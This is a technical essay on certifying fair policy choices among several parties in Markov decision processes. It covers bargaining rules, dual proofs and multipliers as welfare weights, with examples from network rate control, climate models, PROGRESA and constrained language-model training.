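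A disagreement payoff changes the budgets. If B could get 1 without an agreement, the Nash division would give A five eighths of the large server. The prices would rise to 1.6 and 0.8, and B would spend 1.4, while A would still spend 1. Vazirani (2010) shows in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* that, in general, each party spends 1 plus the cost of buying its disagreement payoff at the cheapest available rate. He calls this a flexible budget market.

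### Proportional fairness

Network engineers use the same inequality to share bandwidth. An allocation is proportionally fair if, under any feasible alternative, the users' percentage changes add up to zero or less. This is the Nash test with a disagreement point of zero, because each user's percentage change is then its fraction in the test minus 1. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that two families of rate-control algorithms are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. One family relies on congestion signals, and the other sets rates explicitly from the prices of the links.

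Suppose two links each have a capacity of 1. One user needs both links, and two others need one link each. The proportionally fair rates are 1/3 for the first user and 2/3 for each of the others, and each link has a price of 3/2. Every user then pays 1. For any other set of rates the links can carry, the test value is what those rates would cost at these prices. This is at most 3, the cost of the total capacity. The allocation passes because the test value never exceeds the number of users, which is also 3.

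Vazirani describes an application to 3G wireless base stations, where a router's state changes at random and the router can serve only one user at a time in each state. The goods in this market are the router's states, and the supply of each is the fraction of time the router spends in it. Qualcomm built an algorithm for this problem into its chips, but the proportionally fair solution, which maximises Σ log vᵢ, sometimes gave users unacceptably low rates. Engineers therefore let user i set a minimum rate cᵢ and maximised Σ log(vᵢ − cᵢ), which treats the minimum as a disagreement payoff. The algorithm became unstable because it divided by vᵢ − cᵢ, which could be tiny or negative in its intermediate estimates. Researchers at Lucent instead maximised Σ log vᵢ with the minimums as constraints, but Vazirani considers the fairness of that solution unclear.

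The two treatments also give different results on the shared machine. If A's fallback of 2 is a disagreement payoff, the Nash outcome is (8, 4). If it is only a floor and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the outcome is about (7, 4.67), and the floor has no effect.

### Prices for the states of an MDP

In an MDP, occupancy measures take the place of allocations, and the flow condition for each state takes the place of a good's limited supply. These conditions are linear. Cole and colleagues show that a convex program with linear constraints has a dual almost as easy to write down as a linear program's. For Nash's rule, it is to

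minimise h(s₀) − Σ wᵢdᵢ − Σ log wᵢ − n, subject to the Bellman inequalities for weights w,

where the search covers both h and w. For fast-then-repair's certificate, the objective is 7/3 − 1/3 + log 24 − 2 = log 24. This equals the logarithm of the policy's product, so there is no gap.

The multiplier h(s) is the value of starting in state s. It is 8/3 for a worn machine and 7/3 for a normal one, because with these weights a controller can earn 1/3 more when it starts with a worn machine. The accounting from the flexible budget market also applies here. A's weighted payoff is 8/6 = 4/3, which is 1 plus its weighted disagreement payoff, and B's is 4/4 = 1. The two add up to 7/3, the value of starting with a normal machine, as this controller does.

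However, the parties can't buy separately, because a step of slow operation gives A 1 and B 4 at the same time, whereas each share of a server goes to one tenant. A would choose fast-then-run-on if it could choose alone, so the state prices don't make each party want the policy that Nash's rule selects. State prices can also be negative if some states lead to losses, but the price of a good in a Fisher market can't be. The full market interpretation applies to problems like the wireless router, where the controller serves one party at a time and its actions don't affect which state comes next.

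### Outcomes that aren't fractions

A checker that calculates with exact fractions can store the Nash outcome only if its values are rational numbers. In his 2010 paper, Vazirani calls a nonlinear convex program rational if, whenever its inputs are fractions and it has a finite optimum, some optimal solution uses only fractions of reasonable length. The Eisenberg–Gale program is rational in this sense, with or without disagreement payoffs. Once we know which buyers receive which goods, the remaining conditions are linear in the shares and the reciprocals of the prices, so their solution is rational.

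Vazirani's 2009 paper proves that every two-party Nash problem with linear constraints and rational inputs has a rational solution, which covers a finite discounted MDP. On an edge of the frontier where the gains satisfy g_A + αg_B = β, their product is largest when g_A = αg_B = β/2. If that point lies outside the edge, the best point is one of the edge's endpoints. The solution is rational in both cases. The edge from always slow to fast-then-repair satisfies g_A + 1.5g_B = 12, so the best gains are g_A = 6 and g_B = 4, which are those of fast-then-repair. Vazirani's algorithm finds the right edge or corner by a binary search over slopes, using only linear programs. It avoids listing the frontier's edges, which Chakrabarty and colleagues show can be exponentially many even for two flows in a directed network.

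With three parties, linear constraints no longer guarantee a rational solution. *Eisenberg-Gale markets* (Jain and Vazirani, 2010) describes markets with three buyers that have no rational solution. A lottery over two policies worth (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) to three parties with disagreement payoffs of zero shows why. If the first policy has probability t, the product of the parties' expected payoffs is t(1 − t)(1 + t) = t − t³, which is largest at t = 1/√3, an irrational number.

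The approximate test avoids this problem. With t = 4/7, the payoffs are 4/7, 3/7 and 11/7, and the highest test value is 133/44, or about 3.023. That proves the product is within 2.3% of the maximum. With t = 15/26, the product is proven to be within 0.2% of the maximum. Every number in both certificates is a fraction. A more elaborate checker could instead represent t exactly by storing the equation 3t² = 1 and an interval that contains the right root.

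If the frontier is curved, the parties' utilities at the Nash bargaining outcome can be irrational numbers, even with only two parties. On the quarter-disc a² + b² ≤ 1 with disagreement point (0, 0), each party gets 1/√2. For other disagreement points, Vazirani reduces the problem to an equation of degree four.

### Convexity, fallbacks and stated rewards

The test can wrongly reject Nash's choice if the achievable set isn't convex. Suppose the parties forbid lotteries and allow only two policies: always medium, worth (4, 6), and fast-then-run-on, worth (10, 0). Their products of gains are 12 and 0, so always medium is Nash's choice. But with always medium's weights of 1/2 and 1/6, fast-then-run-on has a test value of 4, so the test rejects always medium. If the parties allowed lotteries, the rejection would be correct, because a one-third chance of fast-then-run-on and a two-thirds chance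 of always medium would give (6, 4) and a product of 16.

Indivisible goods cause larger errors. Suppose two tenants both value one server at 100 and another at 1. If the servers can't be split, the best geometric mean is √(100 × 1) = 10. The Eisenberg–Gale program splits them to give each tenant a value of 50.5, so its upper limit is about five times too high. This error grows without bound as the first server becomes more valuable. Cole and colleagues derive an upper limit from a market in which each buyer has one unit of money and the buyers together can spend at most one unit on each good. When values are additive, this limit is never more than twice the best geometric mean, and in this example it is exactly 10.

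The disagreement point is also an input, and the checker cannot verify it. Suppose B claims a fallback worth 4 when its real fallback is worth 0. The Nash outcome for the stated disagreement point (2, 4) is (5, 6), with gains of 3 and 2 and weights of 1/3 and 1/2. Doubling the certificate's value function to h = (14/3, 16/3) still gives a valid proof, with a test value of exactly 2.

| Stated fallback (A, B) | Nash outcome |
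|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (8, 4) |
| (2, 1) | (7.25, 4.5) |
| (2, 4) | (5, 6) |
| (0, 0) | (7, 4.67) |
| (6, 0) | (8, 4) |
| (8, 0) | (9, 2) |

Each unit that B adds to its stated fallback raises B's payoff by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.75, until B claims 8. A gains nothing from exaggerating its own fallback until it claims more than 6, because fast-then-repair is a corner of the triangle and remains the best point for a range of weights. Any understatement of A's fallback lowers A's payoff.

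If B claims a fallback of 8, no policy gives both parties more than their stated fallbacks, so the test doesn't apply. The selector can prove this with the earlier weights of 2 and 3. The fallbacks (2, 8) score 28, and a policy that gave both parties more would score above 28, but no policy does. Vazirani's 2010 algorithm produces a proof of this kind whenever the parties have no mutual gain.

The proof depends on each party's stated rewards. Doubling all of B's rewards and its fallback doesn't change the outcome, because B's weight halves, but misstating one reward relative to the others can. If a repair is worth 6 to B but B states 3, fast-then-repair appears to be worth (8, 2), and the Nash outcome in stated payoffs is (6, 4). The selector could reach it by choosing fast-then-repair with probability 2/3 and always slow with probability 1/3, which would actually give B 5.33. But the even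 lottery between always slow and fast-then-run-on has the same stated payoffs, so it passes the same test, even though fast-then-repair dominates it in true payoffs.

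## Proofs for the Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and leximin rules

The 80:20 lottery between fast-then-repair and always slow, worth (6.8, 4.8), fails the Nash test, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires it. To prove this, the selector has to show the most each party could have received, which is not needed for the Nash test.

### Ideal values

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that four axioms determine a unique rule for two parties. Three are Nash's: Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence from the units of payoff. The fourth is monotonicity. A weak form is enough for the proof, and it requires that nobody end up worse off when new policies become available and nobody's best possible payoff changes. Roth notes that Raiffa had proposed the same rule in 1953, in a study of how an impartial arbiter might settle such problems.

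If the shared machine could only go slow forever, go fast and then run on, or follow a lottery between the two, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would both select (6, 4). Adding fast-then-repair leaves the parties' best payoffs at 10 and 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to (6.8, 4.8), which helps both parties equally, while the Nash outcome moves to (8, 4), which helps only A. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of Nash's rule to react more strongly to one party's advantage. It also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

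A party's ideal value is the most it can get from any allowed policy that leaves nobody else below the disagreement point. For each party, the certificate must include a policy that attains the ideal value and a value function that proves no policy exceeds it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that attains the ideal | fast, then run on: (10, 0) | always slow: (2, 8) |
| Value function (normal, worn) | (10, 8) | (8, 10) |
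| Ideal gain | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Gain under the lottery | 6.8 − 2 = 4.8 | 4.8 − 0 = 4.8 |
| Fraction of the ideal gain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The fractions are equal, so the lottery is proportional. The checker then confirms that the lottery is efficient, using the weights (2, 3) and the earlier limit of 28. The lottery scores 2 × 6.8 + 3 × 4.8 = 28. A policy that gave both parties at least 0.6 of their ideal gains, and one of them more, would exceed that limit, so no other payoff vector does as well under the rule.

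Instead of tossing a coin at the start, the controller can get the same payoffs by going fast with probability 8/11 on each visit to "normal" and always repairing, because those are the proportions in the lottery's occupancy measure. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a corresponding equivalence for long-run averages.

The proof of an ideal value needs both an upper bound and a policy that attains it. Suppose the selector uses the loose bound of 12 on A's payoff, which is valid but which no policy attains. A's ideal gain then appears to be 10, and the outcome moves to about (7.45, 4.36). This policy passes the proportionality and efficiency checks, but the loose bound has lowered B's payoff by 0.44. If the selector instead offers fast-then-repair as A's best policy, without an upper bound, A's ideal gain appears to be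 6 and the outcome moves to about (6, 5.33), which lowers A's payoff.

The restriction to policies that respect the other parties' fallbacks is also easy to get wrong. If B had a fallback worth 4, fast-then-run-on would no longer respect it, and A's ideal value would fall from 10 to 8. The proof that A can get no more than 8 uses a multiplier of 1.5 on B's floor. The value function from the constrained problem then limits A to 14 − 1.5 × 4 = 8, which fast-then-repair attains. The correct outcome is (5, 6), but a selector who kept A's ideal at 10 would get about (5.43, 5.71).

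### A common scale

The egalitarian rule ignores the parties' ideal gains and maximises the smallest gain. Kalai characterised it in 1977 as one of a family of proportional rules, which fix the ratio between the parties' gains in advance. On the shared machine it also selects (6.8, 4.8), but only because the two ideal gains are equal.

Like Nash's product, the smallest gain isn't a sum over steps, so *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) maximises it by searching over occupancy measures. Proving that the result is optimal is simpler. If we rescale the weights (2, 3) to (0.4, 0.6), so that they add up to 1, no policy has a weighted payoff above 5.6. The disagreement point has a weighted payoff of 0.8, so the weighted average of the gains can't exceed 4.8. The smallest gain can't exceed that average, so the lottery, which gives both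 parties a gain of exactly 4.8, maximises it.

This certificate needs only one value function, but it requires A's and B's payoffs to be in comparable units. Suppose A reports its rewards and its fallback on a doubled scale. The egalitarian outcome moves to (5, 6) in the original units, where A's gain of 3 is reported as 6 and equals B's gain. If A halves its scale instead, the outcome is (8.4, 3.2). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes don't move in either case, because the rescaling multiplies every Nash product by the same number and cancels out of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions.

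A checker can't detect the change of scale, because after the doubling the selector can halve A's weight, and the value function with h(normal) = 28 and h(worn) = 32 still passes. A's past behaviour doesn't reveal the scale either. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that an agent's choices may reveal a reward function that explains them, but can't distinguish it from a rescaled version. They therefore prefer methods that rescaling doesn't affect, and set each party's worst policy at 0 and its best at 1. Normalising payoffs this way would stop the egalitarian rule from depending on units, but the certificate would then have to prove each party's best and worst payoffs, which is more work than proving the ideals. Otherwise the parties have to agree on the scale, and the certificate has to record it.

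### Three or more parties

Suppose a neighbour, C, can heat a greenhouse with the machine's waste heat. The controller decides how often to open the valve, and can set C's payoff anywhere from 0 to 8 without lowering A's or B's payoff. C's fallback is 0.

If all three parties must receive equal fractions of their ideal gains, the outcome is (6.8, 4.8, 4.8). To achieve this, the controller would have to waste heat, since (6.8, 4.8, 8) is also available. The outcome is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because its score of 28 is the highest possible with weights of 2, 3 and 0.

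With two parties, Kalai–Smorodinsky can't produce this kind of waste when lotteries are allowed. If B could gain without A losing anything, the controller could give B that gain and add a small chance of A's ideal policy, and both parties would exceed the supposedly maximal fraction. With three parties, adding A's ideal policy may hurt B, and C's gain doesn't compensate B. The egalitarian rule can be wasteful even with two parties. If A can gain at most 1 and B can gain 10 without affecting A, gains of (1, 1) still maximise the smallest gain.

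There are two ways to extend Kalai–Smorodinsky to more parties. Maximising the smallest fraction always gives a weakly Pareto-optimal outcome, but that outcome may not be unique. In the example, C could receive anything from 4.8 to 8. Requiring equal fractions gives a unique outcome, but one that can be much worse. Roth's *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (1979) considers a case that, for three parties, amounts to a choice between payoffs of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with a disagreement point of (0, 0, 0). The third party always gains as much as the other two combined, so the gains are equal only if nobody gains anything. The equal-fractions rule therefore selects the disagreement point, even though a coin toss would give (½, ½, 1). *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) makes the same criticism of the rule.

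Roth proved that no extension can keep all the original axioms. In his example, any Pareto-optimal rule must give the third party 1. If we add every payoff vector with entries between 0 and 1 that total at most 2, nobody's ideal value changes, but the situation becomes symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must select (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). The third party loses ⅓ because more policies became available, which violates monotonicity. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar, 2015) proves that dropping symmetry doesn't help. Parties who insist on Pareto optimality must therefore accept that allowing more policies may hurt one of them.

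*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) keeps efficiency by choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome among those that maximise the smallest fraction. The certificate then needs one more proof, with a positive weight for every party. This choice determines C's payoff in the example with A, B and C, but with four parties it may leave several outcomes. Suppose C shares the heat with another neighbour, D. Each can get up to 8, but their payoffs can't total more than 14. A and B remain at 6.8 and 4.8, and C can receive anything from 6 to 8 as long as D receives the rest of the 14.

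### Leximin, one level at a time

The leximin rule settles these cases by maximising the smallest value, then the second-smallest without reducing the smallest, and so on. The parties can apply it to gains on a common scale or to fractions of their ideal gains. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) use fractions in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*. They note that leximin then gives the same outcome as Kalai–Smorodinsky for two parties, and that the leximin outcome is unique and Pareto-optimal when lotteries are allowed. In the four-party example, leximin gives C and D 7 each.

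The proof is a chain of dual bounds. Let xᵢ be party i's fraction, and suppose that earlier levels have fixed some parties at fractions zᵢ. For the next level, the selector supplies non-negative weights wᵢ, where the weights of the parties not yet fixed add up to 1, and a value function proving that Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ K for every policy. If the fixed parties keep their fractions, the smallest fraction among the others can be at most

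z = K − Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where the sum covers the fixed parties. If a policy gives all the others at least z, none of them with a positive weight can get more than z, because that would push the weighted sum above K. The checker fixes those parties at z and moves on. At least one party has a positive weight at each level, so a chain for n parties has at most n levels.

| Level | Weights on (A, B, C, D) | Limit | Parties fixed |
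|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.6 | A and B |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 14/16 = 0.875 | C and D |

A policy worth (6.8, 4.8, 7, 7) reaches the limit at both levels, which completes the proof. In other problems, the fixed parties may have positive weights at later levels, because the others could gain if the fixed parties gave something up.

### Errors along the chain

Each level relies on the values fixed before it, so a small gap at one level can invalidate the next. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two parties divide one unit. The leximin division is (0.5, 0.5), but a solver might return 0.49 as the largest guaranteed share. Either party can then have 0.51 if the other keeps 0.49, so each appears able to get more than the guaranteed share. A method that waits until some party can't get more may then never finish.

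Hartman and colleagues analyse a method that avoids this test. At each level, it puts a lower limit on the sum of the smallest payoffs instead of fixing particular parties' payoffs. If the solver gets within 10% of the best value at every level, the result is approximately leximin, meaning that no alternative keeps the lower-ranked payoffs at least as high while raising the next one by more than about 12%. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of parties grows, but if the solver succeeds only with some probability, the chance that it succeeds at all levels shrinks quickly. With 100 parties and a 99% chance at each level, that chance is about 37%, assuming the failures are independent.

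Being approximately leximin in this sense doesn't mean that every party's payoff is close to its leximin value. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, show this for two classifiers and three groups of people, where the aim is to minimise the highest error rate, then the second-highest, and so on.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
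| Second classifier | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even lottery between them | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For any α above zero, the exact rule selects the first classifier, because any chance of using the second raises the highest error rate. But if the optimiser overestimates the lowest possible maximum error rate by α, the even lottery becomes acceptable at the first level, so the rule selects it to lower the second-highest error rate. Group 3's error rate then jumps from 0 to 0.25, however small α is. Diana and colleagues add that these effects compound with more groups.

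In a finite discounted MDP with rational inputs, the selector can avoid such errors by using exact rational arithmetic. Every leximin level is a linear program, so exact arithmetic can reduce every gap to zero. It can do the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian certificates with any number of parties, whereas the Nash outcome can be irrational with three. If the selector estimates payoffs by simulation, estimation errors can invalidate a leximin claim much more easily than a claim about the smallest gain alone.

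### What each certificate costs

The table shows how many value functions are needed for the outcome each rule selects when there are n parties. Each value function for a machine with 50 states and two actions per state requires 100 inequalities. All the rules require every party's rewards, the set of allowed policies and the disagreement point.

| Rule | Further input | Value functions | Inequalities for 10 parties |
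|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | none | 1 | 100 |
| Egalitarian | common scale | 1 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | none | n + 1 | 1,100 |
| Leximin on gains | common scale | up to n | up to 1,000 |
| Leximin on fractions | none | up to 2n | up to 2,000 |

Kalai–Smorodinsky and leximin on fractions also need n policies that attain the ideals. These rules don't need a common scale, but the selector has to give a longer proof. Nash's rule needs neither a common scale nor the longer proof, because its weights come from the chosen policy's own gains.

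On the shared machine, one value function with weights (2, 3) proves that both fast-then-repair, at (8, 4), and the lottery, at (6.8, 4.8), are efficient, so the efficiency proof doesn't show which rule the selector followed. Suppose the parties agreed on Kalai–Smorodinsky, which picks the lottery, but the selector favours A and installs fast-then-repair. A gains 1.2 and B loses 0.8 relative to the lottery, and the same efficiency proof still passes. To catch the substitution, the checker must compare each party's gain with its ideal gain. Fast-then-repair gives A 0.75 of its ideal gain and B only 0.5, whereas the lottery gives each 0.6.

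## What the multipliers reveal about trade-offs between parties

With weights (2, 3), one unit for B counts as much as 1.5 units for A. If the current policy reaches the limit of 28, giving B one more unit must take at least 1.5 units from A, and taking a unit from B can give A at most 1.5. A party that sees the weights can ask whether it accepts this exchange rate, though it can't tell from them which rule the selector followed.

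### One policy, several exchange rates

Because fast-then-repair is a corner of the triangle, any ratio of A's weight to B's between 2/3 and 2 proves that it is efficient.

| Weights (A, B) | Value function (normal, worn) | Units for A that count as much as one unit for B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (28, 32) | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | (12, 12) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (20, 16) | 0.5 |

A selector can publish the weights (1, 1) to look even-handed, or (2, 3) if accused of neglecting B, without changing the policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, worth (6.8, 4.8), lies partway along an edge, so only weights in the ratio 2/3 fit it. The weights are unique where the frontier is smooth, but several sets can fit a kink. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes the same distinction for agents who cooperate without being able to communicate.

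Nash's rule fixes the ratio at 2/3, because it sets each party's weight to 1 divided by its gain. That ratio depends on the disagreement point. If A's fallback were worth 6 instead of 2, A's gain would be 2 and the ratio would be 2. One unit for B would count half as much as one unit for A, but Nash's rule would still select fast-then-repair.

The rate also depends on the parties' units. Doubling B's payoffs halves its weight without changing the policy, so one of B's new units counts as only 0.75 of A's units. A larger weight on B therefore doesn't by itself show that the selector favours B.

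### What a floor costs

Suppose the selector maximises A's payoff while keeping B's at or above a floor. The multiplier on that floor is its shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines as the rate at which the best value would improve if the constraint were relaxed.

| B's floor | Best payoff for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 5 |
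| 8 | 2 |

Up to a floor of 4, A loses half a unit for each unit B gains, because the controller can help B by repairing the worn machine more often. Above 4, the controller has to go slow some of the time, and A loses 1.5 units for each unit B gains.

When the floor is exactly 4, A would gain 0.5 if it were lowered by a unit and lose 1.5 if it were raised by a unit. Every multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 passes the check. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search a knowledge graph within limits on time and computing, equates each multiplier with the marginal gain from relaxing a limit, but only under standard regularity conditions. Those conditions fail here because the size of the marginal effect on A depends on whether the floor is raised or lowered.

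If the selector published a multiplier of 0.5, B might think that another unit for B would lower A's payoff by only 0.5, when it would actually lower it by 1.5. A certificate's multiplier gives an upper limit on A's payoff for every floor, so if the limit is exact at the current floor, the multiplier can understate A's loss from raising the floor but can't overstate it.

Floors can also change weights that the parties have already agreed on. Suppose they agree to maximise the total payoff, so each has a weight of 1, but B's floor is 5. The best policy is then a lottery worth (6.5, 5), and the floor's multiplier is 0.5. As in Benson's test, adding the multiplier to B's original weight gives B a new weight of 1.5.

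*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems that affect many people. It calls the adjusted weighting the "effective welfare direction". In its experiments, floors eliminated the active harm that other mechanisms did to some people, but lowered average welfare. A person whose floor isn't binding gets a multiplier of zero, which means only that the floor doesn't reduce the weighted total. That person's welfare keeps its original weight.

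### Judgements and by-products

Someone may choose the weights before looking for a policy, based on how much they think each party should count. The classic argument for this approach is John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. It assumes that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The version that Treutlein uses also rules out negative weights by requiring that society never rank one option below another unless some individual does. Neither version specifies what the weights should be.

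Weights chosen beforehand can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. In Treutlein's example, two players each get 0 if they don't cooperate. Scaling their utilities to have equal variance and maximising the sum selects payoffs of −1 and 3, which the first player has no reason to accept. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome with a bargaining rule and derive the weights afterwards.

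Weights derived in this way are a by-product of the rule. In an early example from 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. An extra dollar matters less to the rich, so their weights are larger. The weights follow from who owned what at the start, so they don't imply that the rich deserve more.

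Under Lloyd Shapley's λ-transfer value, from 1969, an outcome qualifies if, for some weights, it maximises the weighted total and gives each party its fair share of that total. The fair share is calculated as if the parties could transfer weighted payoffs to one another, and in two-party bargaining it is half the weighted gains. With weights (2, 3), fast-then-repair gives each party a weighted gain of 12, so it qualifies. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery has the same weighted total but gives A a weighted gain of 9.6 and B 14.4. In two-party bargaining, Shapley's conditions lead to the Nash outcome.

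In 1981, Menahem Yaari compared this approach with the utilitarian rule, which maximises the weighted total, and a rule associated with John Rawls, which maximises the smallest weighted gain. For the shared machine with equal weights, the utilitarian rule selects fast-then-repair and the Rawlsian rule selects the lottery worth (6.8, 4.8). With weights (2, 3), fast-then-repair is optimal under both rules.

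That agreement does not show that the weights are morally justified, because they depend on the parties' fallbacks. A party with a strong fallback may gain little from the bargain and so have a large weight, whether or not it deserves one.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists have used by-product weights in integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate and are used to advise on how much to cut emissions. Some of these models divide the world into regions and maximise the sum of the regions' welfare. Modellers assume that an extra dollar adds less welfare in a richer region, so maximising an unweighted sum would involve equalising incomes around the world. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains how modellers prevent this. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions and calculate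 how much welfare an extra dollar adds in each. They then run it again, weighting each region's welfare by the inverse of that number.

Suppose welfare is the logarithm of consumption, and people consume $50,000 a year in one region and $5,000 in another. An extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare in the poorer region. The Negishi weight on the richer region's welfare is therefore ten times as large, so that an extra dollar has the same value in both.

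Stanton objects that the models apply diminishing returns selectively. Between generations, diminishing returns make costs to today's poorer generation count for more than damage to a richer future one, but the weights cancel this effect between regions. She also says that most people who use the results have never heard of the weights.

The modellers defend the weights on practical grounds. Stanton quotes one team as writing that, without them, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". RICE's developers, who built a leading regional model, reported that capital flowed to poorer regions disguised as technology transfers.

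Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article replies that even if redistribution is impossible, a good policy still gives everyone's utility equal weight. On this view, a ban on transfers should restrict which policies are allowed, but it doesn't justify giving the rich larger weights. This seems right to me in principle, though the RICE developers' experience suggests that the ban would also have to cover disguised transfers.

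Stanton would accept the weights if modellers explained their effect, and she suggests publishing results with and without them. She also suggests maximising money instead of welfare, or using models that don't optimise welfare at all. The effect of the weights is still an open question. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) uses RICE to study how regional weights affect the best carbon price, and notes that these weights have received much less attention than the discount rate.

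Analysts can also infer the weights that a policy implies. *International Climate Policy and Regional Welfare Weights* (2010) did this for the Kyoto Protocol and for a European Union proposal to succeed it. The EU proposal appears to favour developing countries only if we ignore differences in income. The estimated weights therefore depend on how the analyst converts income into welfare.

### Weights implied by an anti-poverty programme

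*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recovered the weights implied by PROGRESA, a programme Mexico launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households. The programme ranked households by a poverty score. A household could rank highly because it would benefit more from the money or because the programme gave its welfare more weight, and the ranking alone doesn't distinguish the two.

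The programme's staggered start made it possible to separate them. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, administrators enrolled 320, chosen at random, in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then found the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, given those gains.

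| Characteristic | Association with rank | Implied welfare weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) |
| Each additional household member | +0.116 | +0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) |
| Head of household finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) |

The figures are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.174 means a weight about 16% lower. The programme ranked Indigenous households higher than others, but they also benefited much more from the money. If it had weighted all households equally, it would have ranked Indigenous households even higher.

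This finding is fragile. The implied weight for indigenous households becomes positive if consumption enters the analysis in pesos instead of logarithms, or if the analysis uses only data on who was eligible. An earlier version of the paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), concluded that the programme gave indigenous households 11.7% less weight. The 2025 version concludes only that it didn't give them more. The method must also assume that some characteristics, such as the number of older men in a household, affect how much the household benefits but not how much weight the programme gives it. Officials who misjudged the benefits may not have intended the weights their ranking implies.

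Still, the estimates give people something specific to dispute. After the government revised the score in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households rose to +0.062, close to the median answer of +0.065 in a 2023 survey of Mexican residents. *Who Should Get Money?* (2024) makes a similar comparison for the United States and finds the public's weights more progressive than those implied by taxes and transfers.

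### Multipliers in language-model training

Developers of language models now use multipliers to balance competing demands. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies how to train a model for its main users while keeping a protected group's expected reward above a floor. If r₁ is the users' reward for a response and r₂ is the group's, the best policy favours responses with a high r₁ + λr₂ while staying close to a reference model. Here λ is the floor's multiplier, so it sets the weight on the group's reward relative to the users'.

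The rewards are inferred from people's choices between pairs of responses, and these choices determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to a group's reward for every response would leave the group's choices unchanged, but could make a policy meet a floor it had violated. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the floor and the rewards to be measured from the same fixed zero point.

In their model, a one-unit difference between two responses means that the group prefers the better one about 73% of the time. The multiplier therefore compares how consistently the two groups choose, which may not match how much the outcomes matter to them.

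*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a single training objective that multiplies ordinary objectives by weights chosen beforehand and constrained objectives by multipliers that training adjusts. Anyone who publishes the final numbers would need to label which are chosen weights and which are multipliers.

A multiplier recorded during training may not be a shadow price. In an experiment in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model's measured harmfulness exceeded the limit, then fell once the model met it. The multiplier was a by-product of this limit, which the researchers had set at 1.495 because they judged that it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)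 instead finds the multiplier by minimising a function of one variable, which makes it easier to tell whether the result is close to the optimum.

### Whether to publish the multipliers

The main argument for publishing multipliers is that parties can't contest a trade-off they don't know about. Publication can also expose waste across several decisions. Suppose A and B share two machines. One controller uses weights (3, 1) and picks fast-then-run-on, while the other uses (1, 3) and picks always slow. Each policy is efficient for its own machine, and together they give A 12 and B 8. But if both machines went fast and then repaired, A would get 16 and B would still get 8. Treutlein proves that when the frontiers are smooth, separate decisions are jointly efficient only if they use the same weights.

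One objection is that people will mistake the weights for a comparison of welfare. Stanton traces this concern to the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1932 that nobody can observe or compare the satisfaction of different people. But a multiplier can be useful without such a comparison. "Raising B's floor from 4 to 5 would leave A with 1.5 fewer units" describes what the machine can do. Someone would have to compare A's welfare with B's only to claim that this is a fair trade.

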